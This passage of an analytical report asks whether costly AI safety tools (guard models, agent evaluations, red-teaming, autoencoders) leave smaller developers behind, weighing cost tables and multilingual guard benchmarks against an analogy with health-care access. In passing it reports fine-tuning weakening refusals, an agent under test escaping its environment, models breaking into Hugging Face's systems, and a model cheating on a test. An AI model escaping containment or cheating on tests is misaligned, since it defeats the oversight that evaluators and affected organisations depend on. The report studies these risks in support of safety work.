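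Such false alarms can be hard to see in an average score. *Exstill* (2026) compares two guards from the same developer, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whose average F1 scores differ by about one point. The smaller guard raised false alarms on 20 per cent of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the larger one on 9.8 per cent. Customers would notice that difference much more than the one-point gap in F1.

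Size is a poor guide to quality across different families of guard. In the *Exstill* tests, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 85.2 on harmful prompts in French, while the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 56.6. In *RealGuard*, Llama Guard 4 took about twice as long as the older Llama Guard 3 and was slightly less accurate.

How a developer sets up a guard can matter more than its size. Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the developer decides whether to treat controversial ones as safe (the loose setting) or unsafe (the strict setting). In the multilingual tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the smallest version of Qwen3Guard averaged 61.0 on prompts under the loose setting and 79.3 under the strict one. Switching costs nothing, but somebody has to know about the option and check that the strict setting doesn't block too many ordinary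 customers.

### What a guard costs to run

*BabelSafe* also includes average checking times on one A100 for three sizes of Llama Guard. At $2.50 an hour, the H100 price assumed earlier and probably too high for an A100, a million checks run one after another would cost:

| Guard | Parameters | Seconds per check | Cost of a million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 0.053 | $37 |
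| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.111 | $77 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.279 | $194 |

A small company with a million messages a month could afford any of these, but it would pay more if it had to keep a chip running all day to handle a few messages.

The relative cost matters more for a busy service. According to *PGuard* (2026), adding a large separate guard can multiply the cost of serving a model by 2.7, so a company that spends $10,000 a month on serving could then pay $27,000. A guard built into the main model added 3.6 per cent, or $360 in this example, but a company renting a hosted model presumably could not install one.

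A company can also combine cheap and expensive guards. In one *PGuard* experiment, the cheap built-in guard screened every response and passed only the flagged ones to a larger model for a decision. The average score rose from 95.16 to 96.72. If the built-in guard flagged 5 per cent of responses, the company would pay to run the larger model on only those. The larger model can correct false alarms, but it never receives the harmful responses that the built-in guard misses.

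### Where a cheap guard suffices and where it fails

The two sizes of Llama Guard 3 show how much the answer depends on language. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested them on 100 simple harmful prompts. Because every prompt was harmful, there could be no false alarms, so the number of prompts each guard caught can be calculated from its F1 score.

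| Language | Caught by the 1-billion version | Caught by the 8-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 98 |
| French | 88 | 94 |
| Hindi | 88 | 93 |
| Japanese | 82 | 90 |
| Bengali | 61 | 91 |

The small guard did as well as the large one on this test for a company whose customers write in English. A company in Dhaka would have missed 39 harmful prompts with the small guard, compared with 9 with the large one. The large guard costs only about $40 more per million checks, so the company in Dhaka should buy it. However, the test is very easy, and a guard that flagged every message would have scored 100.

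Spending more does not solve the problem in many African languages. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues started with questions that experts in six African countries had written on subjects such as health, law and religion. They had models use these questions to write local safety rules and conversations that either followed or broke them. They then translated the rules and conversations into ten languages and tested 15 models in three ways: with everything in English, with an African-language conversation and English rules, and with everything in the African language.

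| Model | Parameters | All in English | English rules only | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard | 8 billion | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 8 billion | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (general model) | 70 billion | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
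| DeepSeek 3.1 (general model) | 671 billion | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Llama Guard 3 scored low partly because of the test. The model applies its own fixed categories of harm and can't follow a new rule about, say, medical advice in Malawi, so it did badly even in English. DynaGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and the general models can all be given new rules, but they still scored 7 to 43 points lower when everything was in an African language.

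Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that a larger model provides a "multilingual safety buffer", but their figures support this only weakly. DeepSeek did best in the African languages, but it beat the 20-billion-parameter guard by just 2.3 points. Storing DeepSeek at one byte per parameter would take at least nine H100s, while the 20-billion-parameter guard fits on one. The 120-billion-parameter guard from the same family did far worse than the smaller one. Abdullahi and colleagues think safety training on English material may have made the larger guard less flexible.

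A company could get better results from gpt-oss-safeguard by writing its rules in English, which raised the 20-billion-parameter version's score by 6.6 points and the 120-billion-parameter version's by 29.5. But English rules lowered DynaGuard's score by 7.6 points, so each company would have to test its own guard.

Some of the failures may come from bad translation, since the team used Google Translate and volunteers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. The models also hadn't been trained on African-language conversations of this kind, so the results show how poorly their existing training transfers, not how well they could do with more suitable training. In the tests with English rules, selected models misjudged 19 per cent of conversations in Swahili and 41 per cent in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. At those error rates, the Nairobi bank would have a usable but not very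 good guard, and a bank serving Ewe speakers wouldn't have a usable one.

Training a guard for more languages may not cost much. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity, trains a small guard on 13 of the better-resourced ones, and relies on those similarities to cover the rest. But a guard also has to be designed to detect the relevant harms. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma flagged 6 per cent of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo. Google designed it mainly to detect hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous instructions, so it was poorly suited to detecting misinformation even in English.

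### What a developer inherits with a model

A developer that builds on someone else's model inherits any training the model has received in refusing harmful requests. Hosted models usually come with filters too, but developers using open models have to add their own. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) found that the available tools often duplicate each other and don't work together.

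The ready-made filters are convenient but harder to check. Some services return only a verdict and no probability, so a customer can't work out how many more harmful messages a stricter setting would catch.

Refusal training can weaken when a developer trains the model further, even on harmless data. In the best-known experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two chat models on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). Another model, GPT-4, scored the answers. The share that received the worst score rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from about 5 per cent to just over 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

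Most of the refusals remained, but a company relying on the original test results would have been badly misled. One likely reason for the loss is that nearly every example in such a collection shows the model doing what the user asks. The GPT-3.5 result also matters for companies without any model weights, because the researchers trained that model through OpenAI's service.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may keep more of their refusals. The training data was also general, while a company would normally use examples from its own business, such as insurance claims. The size of the effect in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what a particular company would find today, which is a good reason to test before and after training, as in the $4,361 safety check.

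Several cheap precautions seem to help:

- Qi and colleagues found that gentler training did less damage. A developer can make smaller changes at each step and base each change on more examples.
- Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a model became much safer when safety examples made up just 3 per cent of its training data. For a company with 10,000 examples, that is about 300. They started from a model with no safety training, so they showed that a developer can add refusals cheaply, not that it can preserve existing ones. Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.
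- Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, recommend leaving a product's safety instructions out of the training examples and adding them only when the product is in use. This reduced the rise in unsafe answers in experiments with mathematical, medical and general data.

A separate guard model gives some further protection, because training the main model does not change the guard.

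Inherited refusals may also be uneven across languages, and English is not always the safest. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages. In 22 configurations, the model was more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. In the other 39, it was not, so a company can't assume that a test in English covers customers who use other languages.

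Training a model to refuse harmful requests in more languages need not make it much worse at other tasks. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the scores of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters fell by less than 0.006 on a multilingual knowledge test scored from 0 to 1. But the smaller model's answers became less correct and less fluent in languages with little data, the languages in which many smaller developers would want to use it.

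### Sharing results

A developer could skip some tests if someone else had already run them and published the details. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a standard format for these records. The project specifies what a record must contain, checks that each one is complete, and converts results from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness. According to Hugging Face, dozens of contributors had added results by April 2026, and anyone may add more.

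Sharing results could save the most money on expensive agent tests. If one group publishes the full record of a $9,500 PaperBench run, another can study the failures without paying to repeat it. The coalition argues that using each costly result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. The coalition is promoting its own project, and it doesn't say how often anyone has reused a result.

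Shared results are most useful to a company choosing a model to build on, since they do not cover whatever the company then changes.

Public leaderboards have the same gap. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused new model evaluations by April 2026 so that its team could work on reliability. HELM's volunteers still accept contributions of "notable" models, meaning those that are widely adopted or of significant interest to a community of users. They turn away "low-effort finetunes", which would probably include the work of many small companies. The policy is understandable for a few volunteers, but a clinic with an adapted model has to find another way to test it.

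### Shared test sites, public compute and government testers

A small company would gain most from shared facilities when testing agents. Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent under test keeps looking for ways to reach its goal and may find one that leads out of the test environment. Lu recommends an independent outer barrier that still holds if the inner one fails. Evaluators also need a way to shut down everything the agent has started, including tasks it has scheduled for later or handed to other agents.

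Few five-person companies could build all this. Lu proposes that organisations and countries with limited resources share test environments, along with the evidence that the safety controls in them work. Each new user would then check only what was different about its own test. Lu leaves open how a team would know that somebody else's evidence still applied.

The AI Security Institute's *Engineering Playbook*, released in June 2026, is the closest thing available now. A single researcher can adopt one part of it without the others. The institute shares instructions and code but does not offer to run tests, so the user still has to supply the engineers and the machines.

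Public programmes can supply some of the computing power. The European Union's AI Factories offer start-ups and small firms free use of public supercomputers, but the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States mainly serves researchers and teachers. Commercial donors also set conditions. The company Modal gave the UbuntuGuard team its computing through a programme for academics, which a bank or software firm presumably could not join. There seem to be no figures for how much public computing time goes to safety tests.

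Free computing would save little on the $4,361 safety check, since renting the chip cost only $25. A company could save more by using the free chips to run open-weight models as attackers and markers instead of commercial ones, but it would need staff to set them up.

Access to government testers is even more limited. The AI Security Institute concentrates on frontier models, and the joint exercises between national institutes tested models the institutes had chosen. None of these bodies appears to offer routine tests to any small company that asks. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation came closer in 2025 with a pilot that paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The firms examined the finished applications rather than the underlying models. A company in such a pilot does not need its own evaluation team, but still needs someone who can explain the product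 to the testers and act on what they find.

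## Where the comparison with health care holds and where it misleads

The companies in Singapore's pilot could benefit from tools for testing without owning them, just as a patient can benefit from a hospital's scanner. Whether costly safety tools leave smaller developers out therefore depends on whom the tools help as well as who can run them.

### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the case against costly safety tools would run roughly as follows:

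1. Safety tools need scarce resources: computing power, money and expert staff.
2. Smaller developers lack these resources.
3. The tools therefore make large developers' products safer and leave smaller developers' products as they were, which widens the gap between them.
4. Many of the people the tools should protect use smaller developers' products.
5. The tools therefore fail those people.

Only some safety tools need scarce resources. One comparison of agents cost $40,000, but a million checks with a small guard model cost about $37. Gundlach and colleagues note that rising test prices can strain small academic groups, especially those that must run many models or benchmarks. A small company usually has one product to test, so it avoids much of that expense.

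Smaller developers more clearly lack people than computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, smaller organisations often lack computing power, money and infrastructure, but that passage is about research into how leading companies train their models, which costs much more than testing a finished product. Computing and model use accounted for only $761 of the $4,361 safety check described earlier.

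Health researchers' "inverse equity hypothesis", summarised in *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region*, holds that a new intervention not designed with the poor in mind reaches richer people first. Inequality grows, then shrinks as the poor gain access and the rich have little left to gain. *The inverse equity hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea using data on births in health facilities in 89 low- and middle-income countries. The hypothesis also predicts that once most people have the service, only the poorest will still lag behind.

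Safety tools might follow the same course, reaching developers who serve the least-documented languages last. But frontier labs keep building models that need new tests, so they may never reach the point where they have little left to gain, and other developers may never catch up.

A wider safety gap between large and small developers does not in itself harm anybody. Suppose a large company's model gives unsafe answers to 10 per cent of harmful requests, and a small company's model to 12 per cent. If a new tool cuts the large company's rate to 2 per cent, the gap widens from 2 points to 10, but the small company's customers are no worse off. The critics of urban hospitals made a more serious charge, that hospitals took money and staff from everyone else. There is little evidence that the testers at frontier labs would otherwise have worked for smaller developers. The tools can therefore fail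 small developers' customers only in a weaker sense, if the same money and effort could have protected more people.

### Four tools and four kinds of accessibility

WHO and UNICEF set no thresholds for accessibility, so the ratings below are judgements based on the costs and test results already described. The ratings are for a hypothetical five-person company with one engineer and no safety specialist.

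| Tool | Geographical | Financial | Cultural | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large agent evaluation | Good: the software is free to download | Poor: $40,000 for a full comparison, though often under $300 for one agent on one benchmark | Poor in some languages: automated markers often disagree with people | Poor: needs engineers, a secure test environment and repeated runs |
| Open guard model | Good: free to download | Good: $37 to $194 for a million checks | Good in English, poor in many African languages | Fair: somebody has to choose the settings and look for false alarms |
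| Published set of sparse autoencoders | Good: free to download | Good: smaller models run on a gaming graphics card | Uncertain: depends on the text used in training | Poor: needs the model's weights and somebody who can spot a misleading feature |
| Expert red-teaming | Fair: testers can work remotely, but some of the best known work closely with frontier labs | Poor: 40 hours at $150 an hour would cost $6,000 | Depends on whether the testers know the language and the local harms | Poor: needs more expert time after each major update |

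Distance is hardly a problem for any of the four, but functional accessibility is the weakest point of three. A grant would help most with red-teaming and agent evaluations, but it would do little for a company that has downloaded a set of autoencoders and has nobody to interpret them.

The dollar prices also understate the cost in some places. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little data pay more for the same amount of useful output, and that exchange rates can raise the cost further because providers charge in dollars. If the Kenyan shilling lost a fifth of its value against the dollar, a company in Nairobi would pay 25 per cent more in shillings for the same test.

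A poor rating doesn't have to rule a tool out. In paragraph 70 of their joint report, WHO and UNICEF measured the accessibility of primary care partly by whether other levels of the health system could treat complex cases. Red-teaming would be accessible in this sense if a company could send its product to someone else for testing.

### What copying changes

A scanner serves one patient at a time, so a second hospital needs a second scanner. Software is non-rival, meaning that many people can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, distinguishes such goods from rival ones, where one person's use prevents another's. The design of a disk drive is non-rival because copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. A person's ability to add is rival, because that person can be in only one place at a time and teaching a second person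 costs as much as teaching the first.

If *n* companies share a tool that cost *F* to develop, and each spends *c* on using it, the cost per company is:

*F*/*n* + *c*

The computing for the first Gemma Scope release cost about $110,000 by the earlier estimate. If each company that uses it also needs 40 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, that adds $2,400 per company. With 10 companies, the combined cost of computing and wages averages $13,400 per company. With 1,000 companies, the average falls to $2,510, of which 96 per cent is wages.

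The scanner is therefore a misleading comparison for the cost of developing a tool but a better one for the cost of using it, because each test still takes chip time and someone has to read the results.

Romer also separates rivalry from excludability, which is an owner's power to keep other people from using something. Copying the weights of a hosted model would cost little, but the owner can forbid it. A hospital without a scanner faces a shortage, whereas a company without a model's weights lacks them because the owner has chosen not to share them, though the owner could do so and still have the model. The owner may have good reason to refuse, since anyone with a copy could train away the model's safeguards.

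### Protection that comes with the model

When a frontier lab trains its model better, a small company's product built on that model can become safer, whereas a city hospital's new scanner does not make a village healthier. The benefit varies widely between models. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe requests based on situations in African countries, in ten African languages and in English. A judge model scored how well each reply handled the risk, from 0 to 100.

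| Model | Access | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Hosted | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Hosted | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open weights | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Open weights | 46.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open weights | 32.2 | 76.0 |

A company with Hausa-speaking customers would probably get far more protection from GPT-5.6 Luna than from Llama 3.1 8B. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same family as Luna, which may have raised Luna's score. But this is unlikely to explain a 64-point difference, and people also checked a sample of the judgements.

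This is a serious objection to the claim that costly safety work does not help small developers' customers. Anyone who rents OpenAI's models benefits from some of its spending on safety. The benefit is smaller for companies that prefer open weights, perhaps because they want to keep customer data on their own machines, and training the model further can weaken that benefit. A well-trained model also does not protect a company that gives its assistant access to the wrong customer's records.

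### Whom the tools protect

Villagers suffer if their clinic closes, so they have good reason to want it open. A developer runs safety tests largely for other people's benefit. If it skips them, a customer may receive dangerous advice or a stranger may be defrauded, and the developer may never find out.

Counting developers can therefore mislead about who goes unprotected. If one large company has 100 million users and 1,000 small companies have 1,000 users each, a tool that only the large company can afford is out of reach for 1,000 of the 1,001 developers but protects 99 per cent of the users. The remaining million still matter, and they may face higher stakes if the small companies sell to clinics or lenders.

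The difference also affects what help is likely to work. Villagers will usually visit a good clinic if they can reach and afford it, whereas a developer might decline a free test that could delay its product. A company that tests only when business or regulation requires it won't test more because the tools are cheaper, but it might if a customer asks for the results.

### Where the gravest risks lie

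Referral hospitals have scanners because they treat the most serious cases. By the same reasoning, if the most capable models pose the greatest dangers, the most demanding safety tools belong at the frontier labs. A one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that harms ten million people amounts to 1,000 expected victims, which could outweigh many small failures elsewhere. That comparison depends almost entirely on the probability of the accident, which nobody can measure.

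The *AfriGuard* results offer some support for this reasoning. Weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their replies were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it makes a model look safer than it is. An incompetent model does give a criminal less help, but that protection will disappear as the model's command of the language improves.

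But a model needs little ability to cause many ordinary harms. A weak model can tell a patient to take the wrong dose or reveal an account number. Weaker models can also behave worse, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in Gray Swan's cheating test, and modified models can stop refusing some requests. This evidence comes from tests, and no one seems to have counted actual injuries from small or modified models separately from those caused by large ones.

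Dangerous abilities also spread beyond frontier labs as prices fall. Smaller developers would then have models with abilities that only frontier labs previously had to test for, and open-weight versions might lack the same safeguards.

Concentrating specialist tools at the frontier labs is therefore reasonable for the rarest and most serious dangers, as long as the labs share what they learn before dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. Other developers still need tools for ordinary testing.

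### Skills, upkeep and local fit

The comparison with hospitals is strongest on skills. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognise, absorb and apply useful outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. In one study they cite, students who had learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Likewise, an engineer who has never run an evaluation would find it harder to notice a wrong score.

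Hiring one specialist may not solve the problem. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues, and point out that the colleagues need some background to understand them. This should be easier in a five-person company, where the gatekeeper may work beside everyone else. They also warn that a company that does not invest in a skill early may find it hard to acquire later, which is more worrying for small firms.

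Economic history also gives reason to distrust download counts. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in how soon they adopted new technologies but widened in how intensively they used them. Comin and Mestieri attribute the twentieth-century divergence in incomes to this difference in use. Inspect may likewise have reached many places where few people use it.

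*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their deployed AI systems for accuracy, changes in behaviour and misuse. Among small firms, only 9 per cent do, a figure the paper takes from another source. Some of the small firms that don't monitor their systems may use AI only for minor tasks, where the lack of monitoring matters less.

Upkeep is a problem for software as well as for machines, as HELM's handover to volunteers shows.

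Software may take over some of the skilled work, which would weaken the comparison. In *AfriGuard*, Azime and colleagues trained a small model to recognise whether a reply is a refusal. It scored above 90 out of 100 on African-language replies, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. Thirty annotators and translators, three for each language, had worked on the underlying data. Unlike their time, the detector is non-rival in Romer's sense, so thousands of companies could use it. But a company would still need somebody to decide whether a refusal was appropriate.

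Tools designed for one place can also work badly in another. Moscona and Sastry found in *Inappropriate Technology* that agricultural inventors focus on the pests, crop diseases and other growing conditions of the leading countries. They estimate that the resulting mismatch with conditions elsewhere explains 15 to 20 per cent of the differences in farm productivity between countries, a large share for one cause.

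African languages have a similar disadvantage in AI. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), they make up less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English. In the *AfriGuard* tests, nearly half of the existing guard models scored 53.1 or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. Guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the others tended to flag harmless ones.

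Some languages are left out of the tests. Abdullahi and colleagues planned to include Tumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, in their test of guard models, but dropped it because the automatic translations scored less than 1 out of 100 for quality.

A locally designed tool can still be cheap to run. Azime and colleagues built a guard with 270 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop, that competed with models up to 30 times as large. Its training and test questions came from closely related sources, so it may do worse on real messages. Training and evaluating the models took data-centre chips, and the Lacuna Fund and Google.org supported the work. The guard is close to the 1978 ideal of a tool that may be hard to develop but is simple to use. Gaikwad argues that testing outside the West needs a recurring budget, because a single grant does not pay for the next version.

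### A short list or a referral system

A government or donor could help smaller developers by publishing a short list of cheap basic checks. These might include repeating a refusal test after any further training, trying a company's guard in its customers' languages, running a few agent tasks several times, and having a fluent speaker read a sample of answers. WHO did something similar for medicines, with a model list of about 200 essential drugs from which countries could choose according to local needs. Most small companies could afford the computing, which cost about $209 in the earlier safety check, excluding the agent test.

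A safety list could end up covering only what is easy to measure or deliver, much as selective primary health care left out acute respiratory infections. It could omit harms in Ewe or Tumbuka, for example, because no automated marker works in those languages.

The readiness report shows how a practical rule can have this effect. To help decide which African languages future safety tests should cover, Azime and colleagues sorted them into four groups, partly by how much text and how many benchmarks each had. They put every language missing from FLORES-200, a standard translation test, in the lowest group, except Nigerian Pidgin. That left 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages in the upper three groups. Testers can do little without data, and the ranking is also meant to show where investment is needed. But a donor who paid only for tests in the "ready" languages would leave the worst-served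 people waiting longest.

WHO and UNICEF accepted that a national programme might start with only a few parts of primary health care, provided the others followed. A safety list could likewise start with only some checks, provided it set a date for adding the rest. It could also adopt Gaikwad's proposal that every benchmark state which languages, legal systems and uses it does and does not cover, so that a company that passed would at least know what had not been tested.

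The other remedy is a referral system, in which smaller developers send hard cases to shared expert centres. A hard case might be an agent that can move money, or a failure that the developer cannot explain. Some tests belong at such a centre even if the developer could pay for them, because an inexperienced developer that tests a powerful agent without proper containment could cause the kind of accident it wants to prevent. Lu points out that an evaluation can harm uninvolved organisations, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

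Expert centres could easily receive more cases than they can handle. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that outside organisations could not immediately meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the most rigorous audits, although they could probably offer less demanding audits widely. A centre with 20 testers, each working 46 weeks a year and spending two weeks on a case, could handle 460 cases a year. If 10,000 small developers each updated a product every month, they would produce 120,000 versions a year, and the centre could examine about one in 260.

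WHO and UNICEF expected this problem and wanted communities to treat simple cases themselves so that these cases did not overload the hospitals. They also warned that the first level of referral, just above the village, was often the weakest. AI has little at that level beyond consultants and pilots like Singapore's.

A centre could also repeat the faults of the urban hospital by attracting the best testers and giving them the most interesting models. Adan and colleagues warn that wider access to evaluation can deepen dependence if others still control the methods and priorities. A centre would reduce this risk if it trained the companies' staff and gave them the test data and tools, much as district hospitals were supposed to train village health workers. The companies would need some knowledge anyway to recognise a hard case and understand the centre's report.

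The failures of a short list of checks would be harder to notice than those of a referral system, because a company that passes ten checks has no sign that it needed an eleventh, while one that waits six months for a test knows something is wrong. The two remedies could help each other. Basic checks would show which products to refer, and the centres could add checks for newly discovered failures to the list. But the remedies would probably compete for the same money, as the two versions of primary health care did.

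If a donor could pay for either the short list or a centre, but not both, the short list would help most small developers more, because a centre cannot help a company that has not noticed a fault. But agents that can act outside the company's own systems should go to a centre first, because a cheap check may miss the danger and a more thorough test is risky without expert containment.
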